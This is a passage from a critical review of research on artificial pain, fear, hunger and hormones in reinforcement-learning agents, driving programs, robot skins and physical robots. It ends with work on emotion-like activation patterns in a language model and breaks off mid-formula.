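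Lipton and colleagues prove that this kind of fear need not reduce an agent's reward much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second network is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and 1% of the time in danger, the loss is at most 0.005. But a cooking robot might have to spend 30% of its time beside hot pans, which would raise the maximum loss to 0.15.

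The researchers tested one alternative without fear, replaying memories of past deaths more often, and it worked no better than the standard agent. They didn't test any established methods for limiting risk in reinforcement learning, though they review several. The agent's "fear" is an estimate of the chance of an event that the researchers have labelled a catastrophe. They could label an injury to a bystander the same way, so the result supports the weak claim for people's safety as well as the robot's. It doesn't support the middle claim, because the agent has no internal condition to maintain.

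A badly designed penalty can make an agent less safe. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent to learn to avoid death without dying first. The agent had to find a goal on a simulated pavement, and stepping into the road ended the attempt with no penalty or warning. They gave it 38 examples of short walks towards the danger and penalised it whenever its movements resembled them more closely than a set threshold. An ordinary learner lasted an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150. The agent lasted 135 steps with a middling threshold, but only 108 with a very strict one.

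Under an earlier design, which compared single images instead of short walks, the agent lasted just 61 steps. The design penalised the agent a little at every step, so the agent did best by ending the attempt quickly. An agent that can end an attempt early is the exception to Tomasik's argument that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best plan.

Hardly any of these agents reached the goal. Their average score was about 0.001 or less, compared with 0.77 for a method that starts from a policy already known to be good and doesn't use fear. Sanchez and colleagues treat 0.77 as an upper bound and didn't compare their agents with it directly. Surviving longer without doing the task is a limited achievement, since a robot that is never used would be even safer.

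### Fear borrowed from human drivers

When people are frightened, their bodies divert blood from the skin to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse at the fingertip shrinks. McDuff and Kapoor's *Visceral Machines* (2018) used this response to give a driving agent a danger signal. Four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a sensor on one finger. A neural network then learned to predict the size of the pulse from the view ahead. It predicted a small pulse close to walls and in tight turns, even when no collision followed.

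McDuff and Kapoor then trained a new agent on a mixture of two rewards:

*r* = λ × (task reward) + (1 − λ) × (predicted pulse)

Suppose that driving fast at a wall gives a speed reward of 1 and a predicted pulse of 0.2, while slowing down gives a speed reward of 0.4 and a predicted pulse of 0.8. With λ at 0.25, the combined reward is 0.40 for driving fast and 0.70 for slowing down, so the agent slows down, whereas it would drive at the wall if only the speed reward counted.

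Agents trained on a suitable mixture of the task reward and the pulse signal learned faster and went longer without a crash than agents trained on the task reward alone. Agents trained only on the pulse signal stayed safe by hardly moving. McDuff and Kapoor also tried starting with the pulse signal alone and then reducing its share to less than 2% of the reward by the 95th attempt. These agents went longer between crashes than those with a fixed mixture, which suggests that the signal was most useful early on, when the agents knew almost nothing about driving.

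McDuff and Kapoor also made a comparison that most of these studies lack. They replaced the pulse with a formula that involves no affect, 1 − *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the exact distance to the wall. The agent trained on the pulse did better in both speed and time between crashes. They think the network had learned more of the context, such as the danger of turning fast in a confined space. But the formula was a weak baseline, because it gives the same value to a car running alongside a wall and a car about to hit it at the same distance. An estimate of the time left before a collision, which engineers were already using, would have been a fairer test.

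The pulse also came from the drivers, and the agent had no condition of its own to protect. The middle claim holds that a robot's danger signals must arise from its own needs, yet this signal was useful to the agent even though it came from other bodies. A supporter of the claim can reply that those bodies can be hurt, but they were still not the agent's. The maze contained no pedestrians, so the experiment is only about keeping the car intact.

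### Fear in simulated traffic

Xiangkun He and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore built a driving program modelled on the amygdala. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program trains two agents against each other. One tries to drive well while keeping its total fear below a limit, and the other tries to disturb it by making that fear as high as possible. The fear signal reflects both expected harm and uncertainty. According to NTU (2024), the program had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs in ambiguous situations, and it avoided collisions better than human drivers when a vehicle suddenly cut in. NTU doesn't specify whether the other programs had safety constraints, so the result may not show how fear compares with such constraints.

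Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, define fear explicitly:

*F* = β*c* + (1 − β)*u*

Here *c* is the predicted chance of a safety violation, *u* is the program's uncertainty about its predictions, and β sets their relative weight. When *F* exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over the driving, and the program later learns from what the expert did. The expert may be a person, a set of rules or another trained program. The threshold falls when recent events have not matched the program's predictions. Suppose β is 0.5, the chance of a violation is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.6, so *F* is 0.4. The program keeps driving on a familiar road where the threshold is 0.55, but hands over control on an unfamiliar road where the threshold has dropped to 0.3.

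Hu and colleagues tested the program on 100 unseen scenarios based on recorded traffic, and on versions they had altered to make other vehicles behave dangerously. SAC and TD3 are standard learners with no dedicated safety mechanism.

| Program | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic | Successes, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| TD3 | 20.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
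| He's fear-inspired program | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| Hu and colleagues' program | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

Both programs with fear did much better than the standard learners. But Hu and colleagues' program also had an expert to rescue and teach it during training, and its improvement over He's program may have come from the teaching. Including a learner that has an expert but no fear signal could test this. Hu and colleagues name one such method, HG-DAgger, among their baselines but left it out of this comparison.

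They also deal with the old problem that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. If rewards are bounded and a dangerous course of action leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, they can calculate a penalty so large that every course ending in a violation scores below every safe one. The calculation would be just as valid if they had called *F* a risk estimate.

Rong and colleagues object that in He's program similar positions on the road produce similar fear, even if in one case the neighbouring car is about to turn. Their program predicts how the scene may develop and calculates fear from that prediction. It converts the fear into two signals, named after the neurotransmitters norepinephrine and serotonin, which determine whether it uses a policy for ordinary traffic or one for emergencies. In tests at a simulated junction, they removed parts of the program to measure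 what each contributed. With only the policy for ordinary traffic, the program avoided a collision in 97.8% of attempts, and removing the fear cost reduced this to 96.7%. With only the emergency policy, the figure was 95.3%, and it fell to 86.7% without the "fear boundary".

The larger drop is weak evidence that fear matters, because the boundary consists of a textbook stopping-distance formula and fixed limits on the steering and acceleration commands. The formula gives the braking needed to avoid a neighbouring car as *v*²/2(*d* − *d*₀), where *v* is the closing speed, *d* the gap and *d*₀ the smallest acceptable gap. For example, a car closing at 10 m/s on another 30 m away, with a smallest acceptable gap of 5 m, must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. Removing the formula alone lowered the success rate to 93.1%, so most of the drop came from removing the fixed limits.

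Rong and colleagues report that their complete program outperformed existing methods, but it also differs from them in how it predicts, plans and trains, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of fear either. A clean test would compare two programs that have the same sensors, predictions and expert help but differ in whether their danger signal depends on affect. That difference is hard to define when "fear" means predicted harm plus uncertainty, because an engineer with no interest in emotion could write the same formula. Since the driving studies define fear this way, they can't show that affect is better than engineering, but they are good evidence that a program drives more safely when it estimates danger in advance.

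### Hunger shared with a partner

Yoshida and Man's experiments are closer to the middle claim, because their agents have needs. The simplest version is based on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a partner that can't get any on its own. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent eats, and low energy stays low until it eats. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends.

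The possessor's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low. Yoshida and Man trained the possessor 20 times under each of four conditions. In one it knew only its own energy, and in another it could also see its partner's. In the other two they added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own, and the possessor could see the partner's energy in only one of these.

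Agents that had food rarely passed any to their partner if their drive covered only their own needs, even when they could see that the partner was starving. When their drive also included the partner's need, they shared, and both agents survived for long periods. Sharing agents that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food constantly as a precaution, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner needed it. The same pattern appeared in a corridor where the agent with food had to carry it to its partner, and in an open field where both agents could move around.

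Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. Passing food lowers the shared drive by half of 2.95, or about 1.5. It also carries a 10% chance that the possessor's own energy drops, an expected loss of about 0.3. Sharing is therefore clearly worthwhile over a single step. Without the shared term, the possessor gains nothing by sharing, so it does best by eating at every step, even when it is full.

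The weight on the partner's drive also determines whose need comes first. By the same calculation, a possessor with high energy would stop sharing if the weight were below 0.1. If both agents were low on energy, the possessor would feed itself first at a weight below 1 and its partner first at a weight above 1. Yoshida and Man set the weight at 0.5. This weight would be critical for a robot among people, and the agent's own vulnerability does not determine it.

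The agents were equally vulnerable in all four conditions, so the helping came from the objective the researchers chose, not from vulnerability. Christov-Moore and colleagues, who argue that care can grow out of an agent's vulnerability, could answer that the agents didn't need each other enough. In the open field, the agents did depend on each other, because either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it, but they still didn't help without the shared term. However, an agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, a reward 2,000 steps away has almost no weight. Agents that looked much further ahead might learn to keep a potential rescuer alive.

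Yoshida and Man didn't test any method that makes no reference to needs or empathy. A useful extra condition would have been an agent whose objective included only its partner's energy. In the food-sharing game, this agent would give away all its food and starve, but a robot plugged into the mains could follow the same objective indefinitely. This suggests that an agent's own needs help keep it running but aren't the source of its concern for others.

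In a further experiment, the possessor had to infer its partner's need from a five-number expression. It learned how its own expression related to its own energy and applied the same relation to its partner. In the corridor, possessors that inferred the partner's need this way and shared it kept both agents alive for about 2,800 steps, compared with roughly 340 when they could infer the need but didn't share it. The method works because both agents produce expressions in the same way. A robot can't learn what a burn looks like on a human face by studying its own expressions, so it would have to learn that from people.

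### An agent offered as evidence of feeling

In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) examine whether an agent feels anything, a question the studies above don't address. Their agent has to satisfy three competing needs to stay "alive" in a simple virtual world. It has no direct access to its simulated body or surroundings, so it estimates its needs from limited sensor readings. It then picks the most pressing need and keeps adjusting its plan according to how confident it is that the plan will work. Solms and colleagues identify affect with the rise and fall of this confidence.

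Solms and colleagues insist that the needs must stay separate. If an animal in a burning building is at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation, the scores can't be added into a "total need" of 16 out of 20, because an animal that only escaped the flames would still suffocate. This is a fair warning about the drive formula. In the earlier example, the fast charge raised the motor heat from 30 to 40 units above its set point but left the drive at 50. If the motors seize at 35 units above the set point, the charge would wreck the robot without changing its drive. A designer can prevent this with a separate limit on heat. Solms and colleagues also suggest that feelings may differ in quality because needs are separate.

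Solms and colleagues propose a test drawn from research on animals. Zebrafish return to a place where they have received a drug such as cocaine, although the drug meets no bodily need, and many scientists conclude that the fish like how it feels. In an informal poll at a conference in Kathmandu in 2024, experts on animal and artificial consciousness chose this as the most convincing single test. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave in the same way if signals that used to indicate relief no longer did. They don't report having tested this, and they concede that passing wouldn't settle whether the agent has feelings. Their case is based on the agent's mechanism: they argue that it has a point of view because it has to act on an uncertain estimate of its own needs.

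Many ordinary machines also act on uncertain estimates of their own condition. A delivery robot may estimate its charge from the battery voltage, weigh that against the heat of its motors and change its route when its confidence falls. Anyone who accepts the argument should either be willing to consider that this robot feels something too or identify what the simulated agent has that the robot lacks.

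The case study gives little support to the strong claim that danger signals must be felt, because it includes no measure of safety and no comparison with an agent designed without affect. Solms and colleagues argue that feeling is useful in unfamiliar danger, because an animal that feels itself suffocating can tell whether what it is trying is working. But a program can get the same guidance from an oxygen reading that rises or falls. The predicted behaviour would also be a fault in a robot, which might run its battery flat by repeatedly returning to a dead socket with its light still on. An agent with no felt uncertainty would be safer in that situation because, according to Solms and colleagues, it would notice the lack of nutrition and stop going to the place.

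### What simulation leaves out

Simulated agents can learn from disasters without harming anyone. Lipton and colleagues' agents had to die to supply the second network with examples of danger, and Yoshida and Man trained their agents in the open field for 20 million steps. A household robot must not scald anyone, even during training. Simulations also tend to give agents unusually accurate information. McDuff and Kapoor's formula used the exact distance to the wall, and in most of Yoshida and Man's experiments the simulator gave the possessor its partner's true energy level. A robot would have to estimate both from imperfect sensors.

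The success rates are also far below what people would accept from robots near them. At the simulated junction, Rong and colleagues' complete program avoided a collision in 98.7% of attempts, so it collided about twice in every 150 crossings. To be 95% confident that the true collision rate was below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 crossings in a row without a collision. A computer could run that many, but the result would apply only to simulated traffic, in which other vehicles set off at programmed rates and a child runs into the road only if someone has programmed that event.

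Simulation has a more specific weakness as a test of the middle claim. In the open field, an agent stops moving when its energy falls below −0.7 because a line of the program makes it stop. The researchers have decided in advance what can go wrong with its body and how the agent will sense it. Man and Damasio argue for soft robots partly because a real body could alert a robot to dangers that no programmer had foreseen. A simulated rubber fingertip won't crack, stiffen or wear unevenly like a real one unless someone has modelled those changes.

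## Experiments with physical robots that have artificial pain or fear

Researchers can use a physical robot, unlike a simulation, to test artificial pain or fear against damage that nobody foresaw, but they have rarely done so. Most experiments show that a reflex works on a laboratory bench, and few compare the same robot with the reflex on and off.

### From contact to withdrawal

In *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) aimed to protect the robot, because earlier research on robots near people had focused on protecting the people. Their system responds to a collision with a movement, which it produces in four steps.

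It starts with an imaginary skin 2 cm thick, which contains about ten artificial neurons per cubic centimetre. An object that presses into the skin stimulates the neurons in a cylinder around it. In the top 2 mm, the number stimulated is

*n* = πρδ(2*r*δ − δ²)

Here ρ is the number of neurons per unit of volume, δ is how deep the object has pressed and *r* is its radius. A ball with a radius of 10 cm stimulates about 6 neurons at a depth of 1 mm and about 25 at 2 mm, so the signal rises steeply with depth. The formula works poorly for sharp objects. A rounded spike with a radius of 5 mm, pressed 1 mm deep, would stimulate less than one neuron on average, although it is more likely than the ball to pierce the skin.

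Each stimulated neuron fires for a fixed time, rests, and fires again if the contact continues. The program adds up the firing into four signals, which represent the contact's depth, speed and pressure, and how often it has recurred. It then uses thresholds to sort the contact into one of four classes of "pain".

| Class | Contact | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| None | No contact, or a soft one | Corrects for the disturbance and carries on |
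| Light | Could harm the robot or hinder its task | Retracts smoothly, then returns |
| Moderate | Strong collision | Retracts faster and further, then returns |
| Severe | Hard collision that may have damaged the robot | Abandons the task and goes limp |

In the last step, the controller changes how the arm moves by making each joint behave as if a spring held it at a chosen angle *q*₀. The torque is *K*(*q*₀ − *q*), where *K* is the spring's stiffness and *q* is the joint's current angle. Higher pressure moves *q*₀ further from the contact, repeated contacts raise *K*, and a deep or fast contact adds an extra push. In severe pain, the controller stops simulating the springs and supports only the arm's weight until somebody intervenes.

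The test on a real arm was simpler. Kuehn and Haddadin fixed a BioTac, a fingertip sensor that measures pressure and temperature, to the end of a seven-jointed KUKA arm, and used its pressure reading in place of the neuron counts. As a person pressed the sensor harder with a finger, the arm retreated a little, then further, and finally went limp. After light contact with a plastic cup of boiled water, it moved every joint by 5 degrees and waited four seconds. Kuehn and Haddadin had adjusted these values by trial and error until the arm avoided the cup. They didn't test the arm without its reflexes, so the experiment shows that the chain from sensor to reflex works but not how much damage it prevents. The arm was also holding still when touched, and it wasn't gripping anything.

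They suggest that better reflexes may make collisions safer for people too. Often they would, because an arm that backs away from a hard contact releases whoever it hit. But some of the reflexes could work against people. In the simulated collisions, repeated contact raised the stiffness from 5,000 to 5,500 newtons per metre. Someone trying to push the arm 1 cm out of position would then need 55 newtons instead of 50, and repeated attempts would increase the force needed. Going limp is also a poor response if the arm is holding a pan of hot oil above a child, because the controller compensates for the weight of the arm, and the arm will sink unless the controller also allows for the pan.

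Kuehn and Haddadin distinguish the emotional experience of pain from the nerve signals that may lead to it, called nociceptive signals, and they model only the signals. Their design is more refined than a single cut-out because the response is graded and takes time to fade. Still, an engineer could build it from a description that mentioned three thresholds and a spring but not pain. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* calls the design a first step and treats protecting people as a separate, higher priority.

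### Skins that react on their own

A robot with a sensor on only one fingertip cannot feel contact elsewhere, but covering its whole body with sensors produces a great deal of data. John, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* that sending all of this data to a central processor takes extra wiring and time, and makes the robot more vulnerable to faults. Several groups have therefore moved part of the processing into the robot's skin.

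A team at City University of Hong Kong published one such skin in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2025. Pressure sensors in a stretchable base feed a circuit that, according to TechSpot, turns pressure into pulses like those of human nerves. The skin can resolve a force of 10 millinewtons, about the weight of a one-gram object, according to the thesis *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*. According to City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025), intense or persistent pressure triggers a protective movement without central processing, much as the spinal cord can pull a hand off a hot stove before the brain registers the heat.

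The skin also detects cuts. RoboHorizon's *This New Robot Skin Can Feel Pain, So You Don't Have To* (2026) describes a weak, regular pulse that the skin sends while it is intact. A cut interrupts the pulse, so the robot can locate the injury, and a technician can then replace the damaged patch, which is held on by magnets. The pulse may be the most useful idea in the design, because a dead sensor or a broken wire would also stop it. Engineers wire emergency stops the same way, so that a loss of current halts the machine. If Brand's glove for leprosy patients had worked this way, disconnecting a wire would have set off the alarm instead of silencing it.

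The journalist Ryan Whalen reports in The Debrief that the skin can misread simultaneous contacts. That is a serious limitation for a hand, since gripping almost anything involves several contacts.

*Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć* (Łysoń, 2026), a Polish article, describes NI-skin, a newer artificial skin that researchers at China's Southern University of Science and Technology and other institutions presented in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It has more than 10,000 sensing points, at densities of up to 1,110 per square centimetre. Each point has its own electrical frequency, so the system can read many points at once, and it produces a new map of the contact every 10 milliseconds. The whole process from measurement to interpretation takes about 23 milliseconds. The system identified ten kinds of object with 98.2% accuracy even when the data were compressed 268-fold.

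NI-skin detects danger from the force of a contact, how concentrated that force is and how quickly the pattern changes. It can therefore respond to the sharp objects that Kuehn and Haddadin's formula underrates. A robot hand loosened its fingers when it closed on a prickly chestnut, and drew back from a needle before the point went through. When the researchers then switched the reflex off, the hand kept moving and lost some of its sensors.

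That comparison is good evidence that the reflex protected the hand, and most of this research lacks one like it. However, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels more than a centimetre in 23 milliseconds, before the motors begin to brake. A reflex this fast can therefore protect a thin skin only if the hand is moving slowly or the needle's pressure can be detected before it pierces the skin.

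A few demonstrations can't establish how reliable the reflex is. If a hand withdrew from a needle in all 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Łysoń also raises the problem of false alarms. Suppose a household robot makes 2,000 contacts a day, of which one is dangerous, and its skin classifies 99% of contacts correctly. It will flinch needlessly about 20 times a day, sometimes while holding a glass or somebody's arm. The 98.2% accuracy in recognising objects doesn't show how often it would flinch, because telling a cup from a ball is a different task from telling a safe contact from a dangerous one.

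### Where the threshold comes from

NI-skin protects its own sensors, but it falls short of the middle claim because its designers decided what counts as danger. Other devices fall short more clearly. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* (2026) describes a sensor for artificial limbs that registers pain at a pressure of 12.80 kilopascals, roughly that of a 130-gram weight resting on a square centimetre. Its designers set the threshold where the current in one of its transistors begins to behave differently. This is convenient for the electronics but has no obvious connection with the pressure that would damage the limb or anything it touches.

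*High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations* (2025) presents a robot arm with an even simpler heat reflex. A strip of material produces a voltage when one end is hotter than the other, and if the amplified voltage exceeds a threshold, a motor carries out a preset movement. This is essentially the same mechanism as the 60 °C cut-out. But unlike a thermometer, the strip responds only to a difference in temperature, so an arm that warmed up evenly beside an oven might give no signal.

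*Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin* (2026) represents pain and damage using anomaly detection, which flags readings that depart from a learned normal pattern. This is less arbitrary than a fixed threshold, but unusual contact isn't always harmful. For example, a toddler's hug would be unusual for a robot that had only handled plates.

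These thresholds matter for people because contact presses equally hard on both sides. If a robot's finger pushes on a child's hand with 30 newtons, the hand pushes back with 30 newtons, so a sensor in the finger also measures the force on the hand. A designer could therefore set the threshold by what a child's hand can bear. The skin would then protect people from crushing, but its signal would no longer reflect the robot's own needs. This doesn't work for heat or sharpness, since a knife in a robot's grip can cut someone without pressing much on the robot.

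A limit set to protect the robot could injure a person. Suppose an elderly patient starts to fall and grabs a care robot's hand as hard as she can. Her grip would apply the intense, persistent pressure that triggers the Hong Kong skin's reflex, and if the hand pulled away, she would fall. Because the reflex bypasses the central processor, it doesn't use any information the robot has about the patient. The skin could still send its warning directly to the motors, but the robot would need a way to hold back the reflex while someone depended on its grip.

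In the University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots*, the developers of another skin say that "pain" is only shorthand for learning from a stimulus. Learning is the best reason to use the word, because a robot with only a reflex would pull away from the same needle every time and never avoid it in advance. Navarro-Guerrero's 2016 thesis, *Neurocomputational Mechanisms for Adaptive Self-Preservative Robot Behaviour*, combined a neural network with a model of Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. The system used sounds to anticipate harmful stimuli. The patient S.M., who never began to sweat before the loud horn, lacks similar anticipation. The usefulness of anticipation is a reason to build functional affect, but it isn't evidence for or against the strong claim.

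### A fast route modelled on the amygdala

Pain usually comes with contact, while fear can keep a robot away from danger. According to one influential theory, the brain handles threats by two routes. A fast "low road" through the amygdala triggers a defence from raw information, and a slower "high road" through the cortex adds reasoning and experience.

In *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation*, Usai and Rizzo (2025) describe a controller they built at the Politecnico di Torino, modelled on the low road from the thalamus to the amygdala. A filter stands in for the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. A program trained by reinforcement learning stands in for the amygdala and adjusts the robot's priorities as the surroundings change. A predictive controller then looks a short way ahead and chooses the next movements with the lowest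 penalty.

A simplified example shows how changing the priorities can change the robot's route. Suppose the robot scores each route by adding its length in metres to *w*/*d*, where *d* is the route's closest distance to a hazard in metres, and takes the route with the lowest score. The direct route is 10 m long and passes 0.5 m from the hazard, while a detour is 14 m long and stays at least 3 m away. With *w* at 2, the direct route scores 14 and the detour 14.7, so the robot goes straight. If the amygdala program raises *w* to 5, the scores become 20 and 15.7, and the robot takes the detour.

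The results of this work come from simulations, not physical robots. Politecnico di Torino's *Robots that learn to fear for better risk assessment* (2025) reports that in one scenario with several kinds of moving hazard, the robot with the low road stayed about 3.1 m from the dangerous objects, while two conventional designs came within 30 and 80 cm. Usai and Rizzo compared their design with a standard predictive controller and with artificial potential fields, a method in which the target attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. They report that their design adapted better and needed less computing.

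These are real engineering methods, so the comparison is more informative than most of those in simulated driving. But distance is an incomplete measure of safety. An engineer could make a conventional robot keep 3 m away by changing one setting, but the robot would then be useless in a corridor 2 m wide. An adaptive controller should have the advantage of keeping well away from a forklift while passing close to a chair. To test this, researchers could tune the conventional controllers until all the robots took equally long to reach the target, and then count collisions.

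*Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (2017) found this kind of trade-off in another simulation, in which a drone threatened a delivery rover. The self-preservation behaviours generally increased the distance between the two, but some made the rover reach its destination less often.

The comparison with the amygdala adds little to the engineering. Usai says that the low road is very reactive and suits quick, short-term decisions, so the team is working on a counterpart to the slower route. This division resembles the layered control of much earlier robots. The controller would also work equally well if the two-route theory were wrong about brains. Cañamero (2019) points out in *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research* that neuroscientists disagree about the theory. Some attribute the difference in speed to the level of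 detail the brain is processing, and others propose many routes.

Whether the low road protects people depends on what the program has learned to treat as a hazard. A robot that stays 3 m from a person because the person might damage it also avoids hitting them, but it would be just as likely to keep that distance from someone who had collapsed and needed help.

### Hormones that change what a robot perceives

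Lola Cañamero's group at the University of Hertfordshire has built the physical robots that come closest to the middle claim. Each robot has to regulate its own internal variables and "dies" if it fails. The group changes the robots' behaviour with artificial hormones, which are numbers that rise and fall with a robot's condition or surroundings and alter how strongly it perceives things.

In one experiment, a small Lego robot needed two resources, represented by light and dark patches on the floor of a walled arena. It had to stand on a patch to consume the resource, and it usually looked for whichever it needed more. It had little trouble surviving alone, but when the researchers added a second, identical robot, both died easily. Sometimes one robot blocked the patch that the other needed. At other times, a robot stayed on a patch whose resource it already had plenty of while its other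 resource ran out.

The group added a simulated hormone instead of programming the robots to compete. If a robot was in great need and close to death, the hormone made the wrong patch less noticeable, so the robot often drove past it. If the robot was in great need but still had reserves, the hormone made it ignore its bumper, so it no longer reversed after touching something but kept driving and pushed the other robot off the patch. Cañamero reports that the hormone greatly improved survival.

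This is evidence that a signal tied to a robot's needs can keep it running longer than the same program without the signal. It also raises a concern about people's safety, because the hormone worked partly by switching off the collision sensor, and the robots couldn't tell one another from the wall. A heavier robot with the same controller would push a toddler off the charging mat just as it would push a rival robot. The hormone sometimes harmed the robot too, since one trapped in a corner could keep ramming the wall until it died.

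In a second experiment, one robot hunted another. The prey could heal in a nest, but the two robots were equally fast, so the prey rarely got away once caught. The researchers gave the prey a simulated hormone that built up when it detected the predator nearby and faded slowly. The hormone raised the prey's perceived level of damage, so the prey began to flee before it was hurt and survived more easily. Cañamero compares this with anxiety.

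The hormone's slow fading gives the robot a lingering state, which a simple interrupt lacks. But the hormone also made the robot's decisions depend on the predator's distance, and this early warning alone might explain the improvement. A good comparison would have been a robot with a plain rule to turn away whenever the predator came within half a metre. If the robot with the hormone survived longer than that one too, the lingering state would explain part of the improvement.

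In a third experiment, Nao, a small humanoid robot, had to find coloured balls that stood for food and water. A simulated "pleasure" hormone made the balls more attractive. In some versions the hormone rose when the robot satisfied a need, and in others the researchers held it constant. The best version depended on the surroundings. In some of them, the robot maintained itself best with a constant, moderate level unrelated to its needs.

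The robots' needs were also simulated. Standing on a dark patch doesn't charge a battery, and a robot that "died" was ready for the next trial once someone had reset its variables. The experiments therefore test how a body moves, bumps into things and blocks the way in a real arena, but they don't test whether a robot can learn anything from real wear that its programmers hadn't thought of. That part of Man and Damasio's case for soft robots remains largely untested.

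Cañamero asks when a part of a program deserves a name such as "amygdala", and how misleading such names can be. "Hormone" is easier to defend than most because it is a useful guide to design, even if the robot feels nothing. An artificial hormone is one slowly changing quantity that can influence several parts of a robot at once, and a designer who thinks in terms of thresholds and reflexes might not think of using one.

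### Whether a robot's pain could become empathy

All these signals concern the robot's own body or its upkeep. Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, proposed in 2019 that artificial pain could also lead a robot to care about others. The robot would first learn from its own painful contacts. It would then connect the sight of somebody else's injury with its own pain, through a mechanism like the brain's mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. Asada thinks that empathy, and eventually morality, could develop from there.

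None of the experiments above tests this working hypothesis. Kuehn and Haddadin's arm detects a person's finger only as pressure on its sensor, and Cañamero's robots detected each other as obstacles. Yoshida and Man's simulations suggest that the connection would also have to change the robot's goals.

A robot with a steel gripper would learn from experience that a hot pan is harmless, so it would have no pain to connect with the sight of a burnt hand. Designers could make the gripper "hurt" at temperatures that burn human skin. The robot might then recognise the danger to a person, but its pain would no longer correspond to damage to its own body. Asada's route to empathy would therefore work best in a machine that doesn't satisfy the middle claim. Asada also expects pain to help shape a conscious mind, and if it did, the moral objection to building machines that can suffer would apply.

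Even if a robot's pain closely matched a patient's, it wouldn't always lead to the right action. A nurse changing the dressing on a burn hurts the patient but continues because the wound needs cleaning. A robot that shared the patient's pain and acted only on reflex would stop partway through.

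## Tests of robots run by language models

A robot run by a language model may have something like the artificial pain and fear that designers built into the laboratory robots, even though nobody designed it. The model learned from human writing, which often describes frightened, angry and desperate people. The model also has no bodily needs, so testing these robots is a way to find out whether a machine can judge danger without ever having been hurt.

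### From words to movement

Many of these robots divide the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system in which a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2 observes the room, talks to people, breaks a request into steps and tracks progress. The planner passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. When asked to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it to the shelf.

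Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a planner that takes in text, images, video and sound. If engineers add a temperature reading as the words "fingertip 200 °C", the planner receives this fact about the robot's hand as text, just as it would a fact about the weather.

A language model can also set a robot's joints directly. In *From text to motion*, Yoshida, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) connected GPT-4 to Alter3, a humanoid robot that moves by compressed air. GPT-4 first wrote about ten lines describing a movement, then turned each line into code that set joints to values between 0 and 255. Given a sentence about a cinema-goer who realises he has been eating his neighbour's popcorn, the robot acted out casual eating, then surprise and embarrassment. The researchers had asked for exaggerated expressions, but GPT-4 chose which ones based on what it had learned about people.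 The experiment did not use the robot's cameras, so the embarrassment was a response to the sentence, not to the robot's surroundings. Such a display does nothing for safety, but an internal state that changed what the robot did next could matter much more.

### Emotion patterns inside a language model

Training favors the development of such states in language models. A model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Keeping track of characters' emotions improves its predictions, because a desperate character acts differently from a calm one. Developers then train the model to write the responses of a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

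Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for these states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 for each emotion. They averaged the activations for one emotion and subtracted the average for all of them:

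*v*(desperate) = mean activation in "desperate" stories − mean activation across all emotions

They then removed patterns also common in neutral text. The remaining vector *v* is a direction in activation space, so they could measure how far the model's activations pointed that way in any other text.

The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" pattern grew stronger, although the user still sounded happy. This is relevant to the middle claim because a system with no body to protect produced something like alarm about someone else's body. The test doesn't show that the pattern caused the model to warn the user.

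To find out whether the patterns affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened them while the model was working:

*h*′ = *h* + *s* × |*h*| × *v*

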